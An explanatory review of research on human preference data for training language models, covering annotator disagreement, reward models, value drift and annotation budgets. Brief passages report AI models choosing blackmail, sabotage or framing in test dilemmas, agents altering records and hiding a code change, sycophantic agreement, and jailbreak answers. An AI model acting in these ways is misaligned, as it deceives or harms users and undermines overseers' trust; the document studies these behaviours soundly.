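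The minority does better if people choose less consistently. Suppose each student votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, based on their own benefits. Well-off students have less at stake and sometimes vote for the Pell Grant answer, whereas low-income students almost never vote against it. The Pell Grant answer's Borda count rises to 0.52, close behind essay tips at 0.54. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that people's choices reveal how strongly they feel only when those choices are noisy, and even then only partly. Noisy votes barely distinguish between strong preferences, since a benefit of 100 would produce almost exactly the same votes as a benefit of 10.

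Borda has some advantages. It ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as ordinary carelessness might. It also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, an influence that Siththaranjan and colleagues consider dangerous. It favours compromise answers that few people object to, though critics complain that this rewards blandness.

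Real reward models can also do worse than Borda, because all their scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better, because misranking that pair lets the model fit the other pairs better.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

One remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer to reflect how different judges would rate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where they knew the hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in the other.

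One experiment tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. A distributional model trained on both did no better when answers were compared by their average scores (32%). Comparing them by a score near the bottom of each answer's range lowered the rate to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The harmful answers had a wide range of scores because they rated well on helpfulness but very badly on harmlessness.

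A common version gives each answer's score a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are equal, the result is 50% whatever the standard deviations are. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation also changes nothing. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, conclude that a record of winners and losers is not enough to determine the model.

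Finer labels can distinguish near-ties from contested comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on ties and strengths of preference as well as winners. A difference of less than 0.5 between a judge's scores for two answers counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a significant preference. Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the pair is nearly tied, and the model predicts that 76% of judges will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, the pair is contested, and the model predicts that 19% will declare a tie and 48% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers.

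Fang and colleagues add two rough quality labels for each answer, which record whether it is better than a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judges place an answer above the low bar and 16% above the high bar, its mean quality is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. In their experiments, they took these labels from other reward models and LLM judges, so the estimated disagreement may partly reflect how those models rate answers rather than how people do.

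The table shows how well Zhang and colleagues' models predicted annotators' choices and detected divided pairs. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bell curve, trained on winners only | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
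| Bell curve, trained on ties and strengths too | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The best models improve detection by 0.16 with little or no loss of accuracy, but they would still be wrong about a third of the time when picking which of two pairs was the divided one. That is too unreliable for judging individual pairs, but it can narrow down what people need to check. Zhang and colleagues used the rating model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an LLM judge, by how divisive their answers were. For 21 of the top 50 prompts, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer in all 21.

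A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't show the two that opposed camps would produce. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bell curve with a small network that turns random noise into possible scores, so the range can take any shape. The network's output had more separate peaks where repeated human ratings showed more disagreement. But when the training data contains only winners and losers, the method relies on made-up target scores a fixed distance apart, so the peaks are better evidence of disagreement when the model learned from ratings.

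### Error, plurality or no preference at all

What a developer should do with a detected disagreement depends on what it is. Researchers hold three main views.

The oldest view is that disagreement is error, which developers should outvote or filter out. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement for this or a similar reason. Small panels turn rare mistakes into frequent splits. If everyone really agreed about every pair but each annotator picked the wrong answer 10% of the time, panels of four would still split on 34% of pairs, not far below MultiPref's 39%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues against majority voting but concedes that a 2–1 split could mean one annotator misread the post. However, Zhang and colleagues attributed only 14% to 24% of divided pairs to errors in the answers, and found differences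 of taste or interpretation in most of the rest.

The second view is that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in taste and values. Xu and colleagues distinguish these differences from errors such as misread instructions, which better training or a better interface can reduce. They argue that developers should preserve the remaining disagreement for its own sake, even if it doesn't improve a model's performance. When a system must give one answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling but publish dissenting opinions.

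In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for questions with more than one acceptable answer by letting people judge each answer separately instead of making them choose between answers. They wrote prompts about contentious matters in Malaysia, such as religion and the use of Malay at work, and collected three answers to each from language models. For each prompt, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysian participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and explained why. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

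The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each participant had accepted answers at random at the overall rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' explanations are better evidence that they were making real judgments. A participant who accepts both answers may also still prefer one of them.

Still, the study suggests that some recorded disagreements are between people who don't object to each other's choice. This may be true of the two annotators who disagreed about the blue cocktails.

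On the third view, there may be no stable preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. One PRISM annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

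Those are extreme cases. When the same annotator rated two PluriHarms prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Still, when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. This doesn't show that their verdicts were better, because an annotator who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent. The annotators also used a 100-point scale, and people may be less consistent with that than when choosing between two answers.

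*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested choices between answers directly. After 50 annotators had chosen, the experimenters secretly swapped four of each annotator's choices, so that the annotator appeared to have chosen the rejected answer. Thirty-nine of the 50 noticed none of the swaps. This suggests that they were only weakly attached to their choices, but they may also have remembered the unfamiliar text poorly or trusted the website. Some annotators who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they probably had a real preference but forgot which answer it was for.

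### Telling them apart

One vote per person can't settle the dispute, so developers would have to ask the same people again, change the wording and order of the answers, and clear up any misunderstanding to see whether people then vote differently.

| Source of the split | The same person, asked again | With new wording or order | After a correction or clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Usually joins the majority | Usually joins the majority | The split mostly disappears |
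| Different readings of the question | Repeats the choice | Repeats it if the reading stays the same | The split shrinks |
| Different tastes or values | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice | The split remains, with the same people on each side |
| No stable preference | Often switches | Often switches | The split may remain, but people change sides |

The second row matters because consistency alone doesn't prove that people differ in their values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can choose consistently while answering different questions. Errors can also persist, such as a mistaken belief about canning beans, so whether annotators change their choices when corrected is a better test of error than whether they repeat them.

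The evidence so far suggests that the mixture varies with the subject. In 44 cases where the same PRISM annotator gave very different ratings to the same exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to the annotator having no preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. All the cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as no preference, while most value-laden questions were classed as preferences formed on the spot. They chose the cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how often people have stable preferences. Most preference datasets can't show that either, because the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

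## Which comparisons change the values a model expresses?

A clear-cut comparison like the green-bean pair can improve a model's advice without changing any of its opinions. Researchers have to ask a model contentious questions before and after training to find out whether comparisons also change its values.

### Measuring a change of stance

*Value Drifts* uses 550 such questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. One is whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". The set leaves out purely factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is.

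The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The averages over all answers on topic T are the model's value on that topic:

v(T) = ( average P(support), average P(neutral), average P(oppose) ).

Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers over a stage of training. If the average probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is +0.15. Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the number nears its highest or lowest point. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

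### What models pick up before any comparisons

The largest early shifts came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters on one of two datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

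The models were copying the stances in their training data. On the topics tested, 72% of the WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive, although both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, the assistant declined to answer in 62% and gave a balanced discussion in 38%.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports something similar for much larger models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, applied only SFT, and compared them with the released models. The two sets behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and programming tasks that gave them an opportunity to cheat. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families.

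It is harder to say which SFT examples are responsible. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that an eight-billion-parameter model scored lower on moral reasoning after training on ordinary helpful answers than after training on code. Examples with no obvious moral content can therefore affect a model's values, and the same may be true of comparisons.

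### Small shifts from ordinary comparisons

*Value Drifts* next trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. It compared DPO with two other methods. SimPO needs no reference model, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), the traditional reinforcement-learning method, uses a separate reward model. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supportive answer.

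| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The paper calls these changes minimal, which understates SimPO's effect. SimPO's +0.27 on climate action is larger than the +0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. With all three methods, most of the movement was away from neutral answers, so the models may partly have become more willing to answer. DPO's figures in the table are small because probability moved from "neutral" to both opposition and support.

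The researchers attribute the small shifts to the narrow value gap in both datasets, where the two answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance. Even if all the judges agreed on the winner of such a pair, the label wouldn't show which stance on immigration or abortion they preferred.

Public datasets contain pairs with a wide value gap. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) searched HH-RLHF and several other datasets for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a particular value better than the other. It assembled 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, or 196,000 in total, and dropped values with too few examples. In ordinary training, these pairs are mixed with many others, and the labels may favour one side of an issue in one pair and the other side in the next.

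### What a wide value gap can do

To test the explanation, *Value Drifts* used a new dataset with a wide value gap. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer always won in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer always won in the other. The table shows how far the smallest Llama model moved towards the winning stance, starting from the version trained on WildChat.

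| Topic and winning stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With DPO, the same prompts and answers produced either a model that supported abortion or one that opposed it, depending only on which answers were labelled as preferred. The paper argues that DPO amplifies stances a model already has after SFT and moves it only part of the way towards others. The abortion result doesn't fit that account, because the probability of opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more.

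PPO barely moved the model, which the paper attributes to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. But PPO had large effects on a model first trained on Alpaca. There, labels favouring opposition raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54. These figures need checking, because the paper gives identical drift magnitudes for its Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca. If they are right, the starting point may matter because PPO learns from answers the model writes itself. A model that has learned from WildChat to avoid taking sides rarely writes an opposing answer for PPO to reward. DPO doesn't have this problem, because its training pairs already contain opposing answers.

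The differences between methods may also come from their learning rates. DPO's was 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO, so each step could change the model more.

If people had labelled these pairs, many would have been contested. The artificial labels all favoured one side, but a developer wouldn't need anything close to unanimity to move a model. On a pair that many people label, DPO's pushes balance when σ(d) equals the winning answer's share of the vote. Suppose 60% of judges would have the woman break the news gently to her dying father, and 40% would have her spare him. The balance point is then

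d = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 means that training has multiplied the odds of the majority's answer over the minority's by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would then give the majority's about 98% of the time. Training usually stops well before this point, and *Value Drifts* did not test divided labels. But by this calculation, a modest majority on a contested question could become a nearly uniform opinion in the model. An exactly even vote would leave the odds unchanged.

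### Agreeing with the user

Values also include how a model treats the person it is talking to. A model could become much more likely to flatter its users without changing its stance on immigration, and the 550 questions would not detect the change.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this kind of pressure in human labels. They define sycophancy as agreement that the situation doesn't warrant, so confirming a correct claim doesn't count. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges what the user said) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The margin here is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

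Researchers at Meta examined three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and was designed for studying differences in values.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
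| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, the two answers were equally agreeable. Some of the preference is reasonable, since people should prefer an answer that confirms a correct fact to one that disputes it.

The worrying figure is the +23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. Suppose a man writes that he was right to read his girlfriend's diary because couples have no right to secrets. One answer says he was only looking out for the relationship, and the other says he owes her an apology. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to prefer the more agreeable answer to such claims, while Community Alignment's annotators showed no such tendency. Community Alignment's −2.3 is not good evidence that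 its annotators preferred to be challenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each group of claims in the table had more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 the standard error would be five or six points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ because people had different roles in each. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, so they may be voting on whether they were in the right. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF pretended to be users, and Community Alignment asked people to think more explicitly about values. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role. The importance of the claim had no consistent effect either. From low to high stakes, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

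The study did not train a model on these labels. In a separate experiment, it trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from an LLM judge whose instructions emphasised one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, chosen because they made the judge favour sycophantic answers. Consistently rewarding agreement made the model more sycophantic, but the effect was small and built up slowly. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges emphasised the opposite values. After 10 steps, the difference had been 0.3 percentage points.

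### Which values a model learns first

When a dataset favours several values at once, a model may learn some of them much faster than others. Im and Li (2024) gave an early theoretical account of this for DPO in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They trained Llama 2 7B to say whether it would make various statements. To teach it agreeableness, for example, they rewarded "Yes" to a statement about treating people kindly and "No" to one about enjoying arguments.

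Before training, the model represents each statement as a list of numbers. Im and Li average the lists for the statements the model should accept, subtract the average for those it should reject, and call the result b. The length of b is the preference's distinguishability, which measures how well the model already separates the two kinds of statement.

If a model learns m behaviours together, DPO's first update is proportional to the average of their b's, and its benefit to behaviour i is proportional to

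b̄ · bᵢ, where b̄ = (b₁ + … + bₘ) / m.

If two behaviours have b₁ = (3, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the average is (1.5, 0.5), so the benefits are 4.5 and 0.5. The first behaviour is three times as distinguishable as the second, and the first update helps it nine times as much. If b₂ is (−1, 1) instead, the average is (1, 0.5) and the second benefit is −0.5, so the first update makes the model worse at the second behaviour.

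The loss fell fastest when Im and Li trained the model to agree with Buddhism and slowest when they trained it to agree with average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average welfare. This may simply be because statements about Buddhism have a more distinctive vocabulary. The pattern held when they updated the whole model rather than just its last layer, and again with Mistral 7B. When they trained two behaviours together, the one with higher priority under the theory improved faster.

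Later work fits the general idea but doesn't test the formula. Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that different models learn UltraFeedback pairs in roughly the same order. In *Value Drifts*, one round of DPO on all 11 topics raised support by 0.84 on abortion but by only 0.20 on elections and politics. The model's starting stance also varied by topic, so distinguishability may not explain the difference.

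Distinguishability differs from agreement among people, so a model may recognise a religious or political position that divides annotators more easily than a value that nearly everyone shares, such as tact. Im and Li warn that DPO could therefore prioritise ideological positions over subtler behaviour that matters more.

Im and Li also found that the effects of DPO were easy to reverse. DPO moved the accepted and rejected statements further apart in the model's representations. When they then flipped the labels, the DPO-trained model learned the opposite preferences faster than a model without DPO training did. On HH-RLHF, the early steps of this reversed training undid most of the original alignment.

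### Choosing who gets a kidney

If models learn mostly from pairs on which people agree, they should match people's judgments in clear cases and be less reliable in cases where people disagree. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found this pattern when they asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which of two patients should receive a kidney.

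In some cases, one patient was better placed in every respect, and typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, as did the models. An earlier study had designed other cases to divide people, for instance by setting a patient's criminal record against their number of dependent children. In several of these, most models and most people chose different patients. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people cared more about how long each patient had waited.

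The models' choices matched people's on simple differences such as age, but the models combined these differences more rigidly. People usually favored a younger patient over one who drank less, but they sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

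The models' answers also showed far less indecision than people's. Across 14 cases, people went against the majority 17% of the time. When the researchers put each case to a model 60 times, 0.2% to 6% of its answers differed from its usual choice. People often chose to flip a coin when given that option, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

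This doesn't show that training comparisons caused the pattern. Dickerson and colleagues did not trace the models' preferences to their training data, and the causes could lie in pretraining or SFT. To test whether a small amount of human data could change those preferences, they used SFT to train four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then had the models predict ten more decisions by each person.

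| Model | Two patients, before | Two patients, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Training on fewer than 4,000 decisions changed the models' priorities considerably. The models began to favour lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents, as people did. The best model predicted people's decisions about as well as a simple decision tree trained only on this data. Both may be close to the limit for predicting decisions without information about who made them, since no single answer can match two people who disagree.

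The models also learned to choose the coin flip, but they learned how often people choose it better than they learned when. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped the coin. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable if different people hesitate over different cases.

### Training on hard ethical cases

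The kidney experiment gave the models people's choices without their reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that reasons matter a great deal. They compared several sets of SFT data for improving how Claude Sonnet 4 handled fictional dilemmas in which it could get what it wanted by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text | Harmful choices in the tests |
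|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of the answers | About the same | 19% |

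The advice data only showed the model counselling someone else, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size about dilemmas like those in the tests. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader set of alignment tests.

The last row shows that difficult questions alone were not enough. To produce the final answers, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote its reply. Without that step, almost all the benefit disappeared. Skipping the step that rewrote the questions raised the rate of harmful choices only to 2%. These experiments isolate the effect of better answers to hard cases, but measuring the effect of difficulty itself would take a matching set of easy questions with equally careful answers.

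Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about comparisons. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. They also used their existing preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons, to select good answers to the dilemmas. This worked less well than using an LLM judge that only checked whether the assistant had resisted temptation. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in this setting.

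A model can also learn the wrong lesson from hard cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) drew dilemmas from four classic books and used a logic program to check that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The paper trained a model to argue about the 156 dilemmas that passed, with the model judging its own arguments. According to the paper's subtitle, such training makes models "decisive but pliable". Such a model may sound surer about whether to tell the dying father the truth but still change its answer easily.

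### Are stances values?

A person who holds a value usually expresses it however someone phrases the question. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's accounts of controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes sweatshops help poor countries develop. Scores range from 0, if the model's two answers always contradict each other, to 100, if they always express the same view.

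Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 for consistency and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 69, while GPT-4o scored 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Haiku refused both prompts in 15% of pairs, which counts as full consistency, and refused only one in twice as many pairs, which scores 50. These two effects nearly cancel, and the published figures imply that Haiku would score about 71 on the pairs where it refused neither prompt.

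A stance test infers a model's values from its answer to one version of a question, and a low score makes that inference risky. But a low score doesn't prove that the model has no values. The prompts tell it to defend a position, and a lawyer or a debating coach could write both answers without changing her mind.

Irrelevant details can also affect a model's moral choices. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) took scenarios where the right choice was fairly clear and added text that had no bearing on it. Negative text changed the probability that Gemma 3 27B would choose the moral action by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for positive or neutral text. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't help much.

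Measurements of a model's stance can also be wrong. When *Value Drifts* used DPO to train its smallest Llama model on answers meant to oppose racism, the probability that GPT-4o classified an answer as supporting "racism" rose by 0.18, and the probability that it classified one as opposing "racism" rose slightly less. The same happened with a small Qwen model. GPT-4o may have treated some answers that took racism seriously as support for the topic. The opposite shifts on abortion are more convincing, because reversing the labels reversed the model's stance.

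Preference training can change more than the answers it rewards. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train models to pick one word from a short list. Afterwards, an internal signal that normally reflects whether the model is on the right track was stronger for the chosen word, even in ordinary sentences. The study looked at favourite words, so it is unclear whether moral preferences would carry over to other contexts in the same way.

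A better test of a value is how the model behaves in situations unlike its training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas close to their tests, it made harmful choices less often on those tests but not in a separate set of automated audits. After progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic described simulated deployments in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

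## Where should a fixed annotation budget go?

A developer who can pay for 10,000 labels could have one judge label each of 10,000 pairs, or have five judges label each of 2,000 pairs and take the majority. If every judge picks the better answer 75% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of five is right is

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

The first plan gives 7,500 correct labels and 2,500 wrong ones. The second gives about 1,800 correct labels and 200 wrong ones, on a fifth as many pairs.

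*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a label with a random error rate ε carries at most (1 − 2ε)² as much Fisher information as an error-free label. A label that is wrong 25% of the time is therefore worth at most a quarter of a clean one. To help compare the plans, the last two columns of the table convert each one into clean labels at that rate.

| One judge is right | A majority of five is right | 10,000 pairs, one judge each | 2,000 pairs, five judges each |
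|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 100 | 70 |
| 75% | 90% | 2,500 | 1,260 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 8,100 | 1,990 |

By this count, single labels are the better plan whether judges are good or bad. But the theorem gives an upper limit, which is exact only for pairs with a margin of zero. For pairs with a very wide margin, the two plans are about equal under the full formula when judges are 75% accurate. Keeping all five votes, instead of just the majority, would also recover some of the lost information.

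Experiments on classifiers give more mixed results. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) found that one label per example is best if workers are good enough and unlabelled examples cost almost nothing. Its method gives less weight to workers whose labels often disagree with the model's predictions. With preference data, that could penalise a careful judge for holding a minority view. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples instead of labelling new ones helped more as the labels got noisier. The theorem assumes that training allows for the error rate, which ordinary DPO doesn't do, so it probably overstates the value of single labels when judges are poor.

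Developers can also buy extra votes only where the first ones conflict. If two judges who are each right 75% of the time label every pair and a third breaks ties, the final label is right 84% of the time and takes 2.4 votes on average, so 10,000 labels cover about 4,200 pairs. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated a more refined version, which stops collecting votes on an example once the estimated confidence in its label is high enough. This method labelled about 23% or 50% more examples on the same budget, depending on the setting.

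### What a handful of votes can hide

All of this assumes that each pair has a correct label. If judges are evenly divided over whether to tell the dying father that his brother has died, a single vote can't show the division. Five votes would still be unanimous one time in sixteen. The rule that stops when two judges agree would stop after two votes half the time and record a clear winner.

A split vote is also weak evidence that a pair is contested. Five judges who are each right 75% of the time will split 3–2 on 35% of pairs that have a correct answer, compared with 63% of pairs for five judges drawn from two equal camps. More votes would separate these two cases, but Saravanan and colleagues proved that no number of votes could separate an evenly contested pair from a near-tie.

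### Cheap questions that separate near-ties from disputes

Changing the answers judges can choose from costs less than hiring more judges. The table shows the expected answers for a near-tied pair and a contested pair.

| What the developer asks | "Ash" or "Smoky" for a grey cat | Whether to tell the dying father |
|---|---|---|
| Is either answer better? | Mostly "about the same" | Seldom "about the same" |
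| How much better? | "Slightly", in both directions | "Much", in both directions |
| The same question, some days later | Many judges switch | Few judges switch |
| Why? | "I just like it" | "He has a right to know", "It would be cruel" |

The tie option is the easiest to add, but annotation guidelines usually rule it out, according to Chen and colleagues. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, warns that forced choices between similar items add noticeable noise. A developer who needs a winner for every pair can still offer a tie and then ask which answer the judge would pick if pressed. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* simulates this procedure. Ties can't replace ordinary comparisons, because a reward model trained only on ties can fit them all by giving every answer the same score, as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out.

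How strongly a judge prefers an answer may help predict whether they will stand by their choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again and favoured the same answer in 68%. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) when they had first called an answer "slightly better", which implies 74% for the rest. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. Still, the paper dropped the "slightly better" comparisons from its tests of models.

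Asking judges the same question again is expensive if the aim is to classify each pair, but not if it is to estimate how much of the disagreement across a dataset is firm. Suppose a developer uses 500 labels for second opinions from different judges and 500 for repeating questions to the same judges. If different judges disagree 40% of the time and judges contradict themselves 32% of the time, the formula from Saravanan and colleagues gives an average persistent disagreement τ of 2 × (0.40 − 0.32) = 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.06. There would be some firm disagreement, but most of the conflicting votes would come from judges who waver. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that judges' inconsistency varies by domain, so the repeated questions should cover every domain in the dataset.

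Reasons take longer to write and read, so it makes sense to ask for them mainly when a judge strongly contradicts an earlier one. They are also the best way to discover that someone misread the question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a cheap step in which a language model estimates how objective and how controversial a question is before people see the pair. A developer could use such estimates to decide which pairs get more votes, although they are no substitute for finding out whether people disagree.

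### Dividing the work between people and models

LLM judges are now so cheap that a developer can have them label every comparison and use people only where they add something, but it is hard to know which comparisons those are.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes an early answer from the research institute Ai2. The team collected human and GPT-4 labels for the more than 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, and recorded their RewardBench scores. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from the kinds of pairs that people had labelled, such as those with long prompts or similar answers, so they could compare many mixtures without training on each one. The reward model did better with human labels on about 37% of the pairs than with human labels on all of them.

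Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a human annotator and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. The method saves human labeling only on later datasets, because training its regression required human labels for all of MultiPref. It is also designed to achieve a high RewardBench score, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising that score from about 80 to over 90 doesn't reliably improve results on other benchmarks.

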